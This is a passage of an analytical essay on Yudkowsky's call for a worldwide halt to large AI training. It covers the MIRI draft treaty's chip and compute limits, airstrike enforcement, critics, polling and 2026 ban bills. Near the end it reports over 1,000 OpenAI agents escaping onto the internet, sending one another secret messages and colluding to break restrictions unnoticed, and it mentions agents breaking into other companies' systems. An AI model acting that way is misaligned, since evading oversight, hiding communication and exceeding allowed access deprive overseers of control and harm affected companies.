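A ceiling also fails if one capable country ignores it. Scher and his co-authors estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not make others stop, the next actor would probably catch up in a couple of years, close to the interval Yudkowsky assumed in 2022.

In his clarification of 31 March, Yudkowsky argues that his coalition would not need Russia's signature or be deterred by its threats. Suppose the United States, Britain and China believed that a large training run might kill their entire populations. If Russia then started to build a large cluster, they would rather bomb it than let it run, even if they were certain that Russia would retaliate with nuclear weapons.

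Russia might not believe this. It might build the cluster because it assumes nobody would risk nuclear war over a data centre, and discover its mistake too late. Yudkowsky therefore wants the coalition to announce well in advance what it will do. He thinks both world wars started because countries were unclear about what they would do. He adds that an announcement would matter even if large clusters were in fact harmless, because the coalition would still act on its belief that they are dangerous.

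The argument works only if the coalition is nearly as sure of the danger as Yudkowsky is. For someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, even a nuclear war is the lesser disaster. A government that puts the chance of extinction at 10% would be weighing a possible catastrophe against a retaliation it thinks certain. It might well back down, and Russia would know that.

Yudkowsky concedes that his plan goes beyond normal treaties, since most international agreements, including those on nuclear non-proliferation, bind only the countries that sign them. He cites as a precedent Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. Without the strike, he argues, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait.

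The bombing of Osirak shows that a state will attack a building because of what it might one day produce. It is a weaker model for enforcing a treaty, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Israel, the attacker, had not.

The treaty on the book's website includes a clause that permits the airstrike. If a member has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence, it may sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware. Except in emergencies, it must try sanctions and other pressure first. It must state publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Members promise not to retaliate against such strikes, but non-signatories are not bound by that promise, so the nuclear risk in the essay remains.

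Abecassis presents the MIRI agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison makes the idea sound less novel, but members would still have to trust one another with a list of their most valuable targets. Iran agreed under its 2015 nuclear deal to run its centrifuges at only two sites, and Israel and the United States bombed both in June 2025. The treaty's annotations cite this to show that gathering dangerous equipment in known places makes it easier to strike. A government told to gather its AI chips could hide some for the same reason.

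### From eight chips to a draft agreement

The essay did not specify its limits, but the book and the two drafts do. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should own more than about eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without monitoring. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they admit that something would be lost, but argue that a limit set too low would only slow a few people's progress on interesting projects, while one set too high would lead to everyone's death. They also call for a ban on research, which the essay did not.

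The two drafts double the chip limit to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, and the MIRI agreement adds limits on training:

- It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations.
- It bans further training of existing models above 10²³ operations.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve each run in writing, and the developers may use only techniques on an approved list.
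- Below 10²², developers need no permission.

The 10²⁴ limit is a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, and between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. The chip limit helps enforce it, because 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Unlike the essay's ceiling, this limit does not fall automatically. The head of the agreement's technical body can lower it for thirty days in an emergency, but the United States and China must both consent to keep it lower after that.

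Scher and colleagues' agreement would let large clusters keep running existing systems such as ChatGPT, whereas the essay would shut those clusters down. Countries would have 120 days to put every larger group of chips into declared data centres, with inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use to check that nobody was training a new model. Inspectors could also require slow cables, because training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does.

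This preserves a great deal of useful AI, but a government that expelled the inspectors would already have the chips. Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that if countries dismantled the chips and the factories, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They are also less strict than the essay, which allows no exceptions for militaries. Their limits apply to everyone, but foreign inspectors may get less access to sensitive sites.

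The most important addition is the restriction on research. The agreement would ban or supervise work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient chips. No country could fund, teach or publish the banned work. Together with the limits on chips and training, the research restriction meets, in theory, the condition Yudkowsky set in 2022.

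### Can governments enforce it?

Ideas are harder to inspect than data centres. Scher and his co-authors are somewhat reassured that so few people have the skills to advance the most capable models, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments could interview them, track where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers. But according to the treaty's annotations, a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. A single discovery, the transformer, also cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to two years' progress at the old rate.

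The law is uncertain too. The drafts cite the American rule that certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1979, a magazine's plan to describe how the hydrogen bomb works led to a case in which the Supreme Court might have decided whether that rule is constitutional, but the government dropped the case.

Critics doubt that such controls would hold. One online commenter argued that companies already keep some of their advances as trade secrets, hidden from regulators, and predicted that the United States and China would both cheat by building hidden data centres. Someone replied that the two countries could hardly hide these data centres from each other's intelligence services. The annotations support this reply for large sites, since they describe data centres with 100,000 chips as easy to find and those with 10,000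 as probably easy too. According to the annotations, it is uncertain whether sites with 1,000 chips would be easy to find, and groups of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. The limit of 16 chips is well below that.

Any breach of the research ban would make this worse, because the chip limit would have to fall along with the ceiling. If algorithms improved by a factor of ten a year, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to fewer than two after one year. The MIRI agreement used the older factor of three to explain why research had to stop. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published a month later by a member of the same team, estimated a factor of 16 to 60 for 2023 to 2025 and guessed about 20 for the following year.

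Another commenter thought the chip limit was far too strict. Sixteen H100s would need about 2,000 years to repeat the largest training run of the time, and that run had not caused a catastrophe. But if algorithms improved tenfold each year, then after little more than three years the same chips could match that run's result in a single year. The objection is stronger if the research ban holds, because 16 chips would be very safe if algorithms stopped improving. The MIRI team defends the limit on the grounds that nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous.

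The agreement also depends on what existing AI systems can do. Its drafters wrote that, as of August 2025, these systems did not obviously seem able to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. If they could, inspectors would have to check how people used them as well as whether anyone was training new ones, and the drafters warn that this might be impossible.

That assumption is quickly becoming outdated. In July 2026, researchers at Epoch AI examined the code for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, for signs that AI was speeding up its development. The share of working days on which contributors added code that would normally take very high effort had risen from about 2% to about 8% in a year. On the book's website, the answer to *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?* begins "By acting soon."

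## How the call for a shutdown was received, from 2023 to 2026

Most of the measures in the TIME essay are controls on chips and training, but several outlets led with the airstrikes. DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, put the line about destroying a rogue data centre in its headline. Pirate Wires' *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* mocked the same line. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* went further, reporting that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology".

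Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the essay at the White House press briefing on 30 March 2023, the day after it appeared. He first asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as the signatories of the pause letter wanted. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, pointed to a set of principles that the administration had published the previous October and said that a "comprehensive process" was under way. Doocy then cited an expert from MIRI who said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she would agree that this did not sound good.

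According to the White House transcript (2023), Jean-Pierre and others in the room laughed, and she remarked on Doocy's delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. She repeated that a comprehensive process was in place. When he asked whether President Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware, she said the administration was taking the subject very seriously. The *Independent* reported the exchange two days later in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023).

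Yudkowsky was more struck by the people who took him seriously. He told TIME in a profile later that year that before going on Bankless he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", but people had listened, "so I doubled down on that". Their response was a second reason for him to go public, besides his friends' reports. He went on to appear on a podcast hosted by Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman, and to give a TED talk.

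### Did he call for violence?

Yudkowsky answered this charge on 30 March in a note added to the essay. He cited George Orwell and Robert Heinlein in arguing that politics rests on force and that writers should admit it. People who defy a law go to jail, he wrote, and an effective treaty may require war or sanctions that starve families. He accepted that critics could argue his treaty was not worth that harm, but thought they should not punish him for acknowledging it.

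He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force. He thinks many local planning rules are wrong and knows that the police ultimately enforce them, but he does not want anyone to shoot a city councillor. He worried that people who call a treaty "violence" blur this distinction and might encourage terrorism.

A Pirate Wires writer suspected that most people who predict a catastrophe do not believe in it, because they behave too moderately. But even someone who shares all of Yudkowsky's beliefs has no reason to attack a laboratory. The other laboratories would carry on, according to the argument in his 2022 list, and the treaty he wants would probably lose much of its public support.

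The distinction works less well between countries. A national law applies to everyone in the country, but Yudkowsky offers only the Osirak precedent, not a legal basis, for striking a country that has not signed the treaty.

On 31 March Yudkowsky responded to the criticism about nuclear weapons. The essay asks allied nuclear powers to "run some risk of nuclear exchange", by which he meant the risk that a country hit by a conventional strike would retaliate with nuclear weapons. He still supported the taboo against using them first. VICE was therefore wrong about the threat to "nuke" countries. Its headline was closer to the truth, since the essay ranks preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

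VICE also objected on practical grounds, arguing that the United States had just shot down a Chinese balloon and that neither country would tolerate an airstrike on one of its data centres. A critic on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, developed the point by imagining that Xi Jinping gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance that the United States would comply below 1%, because giving in would invite more ultimatums, and thought it more likely to speed up its research and hide its data centres.

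Defenders of the essay replied that countries would start with diplomacy, then try sanctions and threats, and would strike only if those failed. The critic asked them to compare two treaties, identical except that only one permits strikes on nuclear powers. The treaties would differ only after everything else had failed, and the ultimatum would be no more believable then than before.

This seems right, but it assumes that the two sides disagree about the danger. The critic conceded that the clause might work if an AI had already killed millions, because both sides would then see large clusters as worse than nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky needs governments to be that frightened without such a disaster.

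### Is the danger great enough?

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was spending the year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, responded within days. Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, put four questions to people who wanted a pause:

- Would their reasons also have stopped the printing press?
- Why six months?
- When would anyone know that it was safe to resume?
- Had they been ridiculing GPT as unimpressive until the week before?

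He thought many signatories of the pause letter would struggle with these, but that Yudkowsky could answer them all. He also thought Yudkowsky's conclusions followed from his premises.

Aaronson did not accept the premises. He wrote that there were "a few too many gaps" in the story that begins with training GPT-5 and ends with the death of his children. He could just as easily imagine GPT-5 saving the world, and he did not see why the story ending in death was a thousand or a million times more likely. He added that a single major tragedy caused by a generative AI model might be enough to persuade him to support a pause.

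One of his readers replied that even a 50% chance of doom would justify Yudkowsky's plan. A rough calculation supports the reader. Suppose a nuclear war would kill half of humanity, and a halt has an even chance of preventing an extinction that would otherwise happen. If the risk of extinction is 20%, the halt lowers it to 10%. Counting only people now alive, that justifies raising the risk of nuclear war by anything less than 20 percentage points. If the risk of extinction is 1%, the increase must be less than one point.

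These figures are invented and leave out AI's possible benefits, but they help show where people disagree. A participant in the forum discussion who put the risk of doom below 20% called the plan "absolutely insane". By this calculation, at a 20% risk of doom, the plan is a bad bet if it raises the risk of nuclear war by more than 20 percentage points. If doom is less likely, a smaller increase is enough to make it a bad bet. The participant clearly expected a large increase, and described bombing Chinese data centres as suicidal.

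Others thought the danger was mostly imaginary. VICE wrote that existing systems had no real mind, and that governments should deal with present harms, such as police facial recognition that had put innocent Black people in jail. A 2023 essay on the same forum argued more carefully that GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult, and that companies had commercial reasons to train their systems to be kind. The writer would not have been surprised if most advanced AIs turned out to be more ethical than most people.

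This is some evidence against the idea that human values are too complicated for a machine to learn. But in the TIME essay, Yudkowsky worries that AI will not care about people, and an AI could understand people perfectly without caring about them.

The prediction about kindness looks worse after the summer of 2026. According to a September statement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own. They sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. These events show that companies cannot reliably train their systems to respect limits, but not that a more capable system would kill everyone. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*,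 Kraus's 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, had made the complaint in its title some months earlier.

### Would the halt end badly, or never end?

If governments stop only the training of new models, companies can keep accumulating chips and researchers can keep improving algorithms, so capabilities might jump as soon as the halt ends. Suppose that each year the stock of chips doubles and the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three. After five years, companies would have 32 times as many chips, and algorithms would be 243 times as efficient. The first new training run could be equivalent to one nearly 8,000 times larger than any before the halt.

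This is a serious problem for a pause like the one in the pause letter, but a smaller one for Yudkowsky's proposal to shut down the large clusters and track chip sales. Those measures would address the factor of 32, but the factor of 243 would remain unless research stopped too.

Other critics feared that a halt would never end. Henry Kautz, commenting on Aaronson's post, thought it was wishful thinking to expect a government moratorium to last only six months, and predicted years of lost funding in the United States and Europe while China pushed ahead. The 2023 forum essay gave a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date.

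The writer described three ways this could happen. Governments might ban advanced AI outright. They might extend a temporary pause, as Germany did when its three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a plan to abandon it. Or they might regulate so strictly that the effect is the same, as with American nuclear power, whose capacity has barely grown since 1990. If unused hardware built up during a pause, an extension would be more likely, because the pause would become more dangerous to lift the longer it lasted.

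Yudkowsky openly asks for an indefinite halt, so this objection matters to him only if a long halt is bad in itself. The writer argued that it is. Human-level AI might eventually require only about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million at the time. Even if a ban made computer hardware eleven times as expensive, falling prices could cancel the increase within about a decade. To keep anyone from building AI after that, governments would need something like a global police state, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join. Meanwhile, people would go without the wealth and medical treatments AI might have brought.

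The writer compared supporters of a halt to the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell had been a well-known pacifist in the First World War, but in the late 1940s he concluded that humanity could be saved from nuclear war only by telling the Soviet Union to submit to a world government or face a nuclear attack. Humanity has survived without a world government.

One reader replied that countries would almost certainly abandon a pause rather than submit to totalitarian rule. That makes the police state less likely, but only because the pause would collapse. Another thought that if AI would otherwise kill everyone, a pause of several decades would be worthwhile even for a 20% chance of becoming fairly confident about safety. The writer partly agreed, accepting that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe. Much of this dispute is therefore again about how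 large the danger is.

### Did asking for so much help?

Some supporters defended the essay on tactical grounds, because they thought an extreme demand makes milder ones look reasonable and so widens the range of policies that politicians can discuss. Others expected the essay to alienate people who wanted safer AI but still wanted to use it.

One participant tested this by sending the essay to four friends who did not work on AI. One found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but favoured slowing development drastically because experts were worried. Another wanted safeguards but found the essay overwrought and thought its argument skipped steps. Neither seems to have been alienated, and neither asked for a worldwide halt. The test was very small, and the participant had chosen unusually thoughtful friends.

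Calls for AI regulation did become much more common, according to the 2023 forum essay, which says that hardly anyone in the field had demanded strict rules at once before 2022. But its writer attributed the change mainly to better AI and more public attention. The pause letter also came out before Yudkowsky's essay, so his essay cannot have made the letter look moderate when it appeared.

His book has had some visible influence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien report that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026, and that its admirers range from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, the former White House adviser. Much of their review of the year is about runaway AI agents, which broke into other companies' systems in July. Politicians who now want a ban mostly cite the same incidents. The AI companies'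 own accidents seem to have done more than Yudkowsky to make the idea urgent, though he may have made it familiar.

### What the public thinks

In 2021 Yudkowsky saw little use in public fear of AI, and until early 2023 he assumed that stopping had no popular support. He seems to have been right to change his mind, since a majority of Americans in an April 2023 YouGov poll supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development.

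That answer falls far short of support for the TIME essay. People can be afraid of AI and want only better safety rules. A six-month pause is a far smaller sacrifice than a halt that might last decades, and someone who wants such a pause has not agreed to risk war with a nuclear power to enforce it.

People also want AI to slow down for different reasons. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, cites another poll in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. In 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also proposed a moratorium on building AI data centres. Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, describes the moratorium as both a response to an energy crisis and a way to allow time for federal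 safeguards. Such concerns bring more support for a halt, but some of these supporters might be satisfied with data centres that use less power.

### Who asks for a ban now

On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced later that month. It resembles the TIME essay's proposal in some ways but would require less.

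| | TIME essay, 2023 | Sanders and Casar's bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Indefinite halt to large training runs | Pause until a new federal agency has set safety rules |
| Superintelligence | No separate rule | Permanent ban |
| Other countries | Worldwide halt | The United States must seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls |
| Enforcement | Airstrikes on rogue data centres if necessary | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies |

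A pause in one country only buys time, by the reasoning in item 4. Sanders agrees that the United States would eventually need China's cooperation. According to Cappelletti, Sanders compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill from Sanders's office, defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

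Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism. The bill would also forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Its sponsors say existing models already have that capacity.

Yudkowsky might not see that as an objection, since he wanted to shut down the clusters behind the leading models of 2023. But a ban based on what a system can do is harder to enforce than a ceiling on computing power. Inspectors can measure the size of a training run before it starts, but often nobody knows what a model can do until it exists.

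Employees of leading AI companies also endorsed the bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. In Britain, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 members of the House of Commons and the House of Lords had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. In September 2026, TIME, which had published Yudkowsky's demand, published a similar one. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot".

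Soares is still not optimistic. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

### What governments have done

No government has adopted anything like the halt Yudkowsky called for. Burnham's government said a ban was not the right approach. In the United States, Cappelletti wrote that the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight, even from the heads of AI companies. A rival bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would only have a federal agency publish guidelines for using AI agents safely, and Common Dreams pointed out that these would be voluntary.

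Trump's policy is also voluntary. On 29 September he and AI companies signed a set of commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

At the United Nations in September, world leaders called for a more careful pace of AI development and more coordination. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, but said the situation required practical solutions.

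In November, Casar suggested a narrower law for the new Congress, writing "Ban RSI". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. The day before, the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Reason reports that Casar hopes a "skinny bill" could win some Republican votes. Such a law would not restrict chips, but it would restrict one source of the algorithmic progress that the TIME essay did little to stop.
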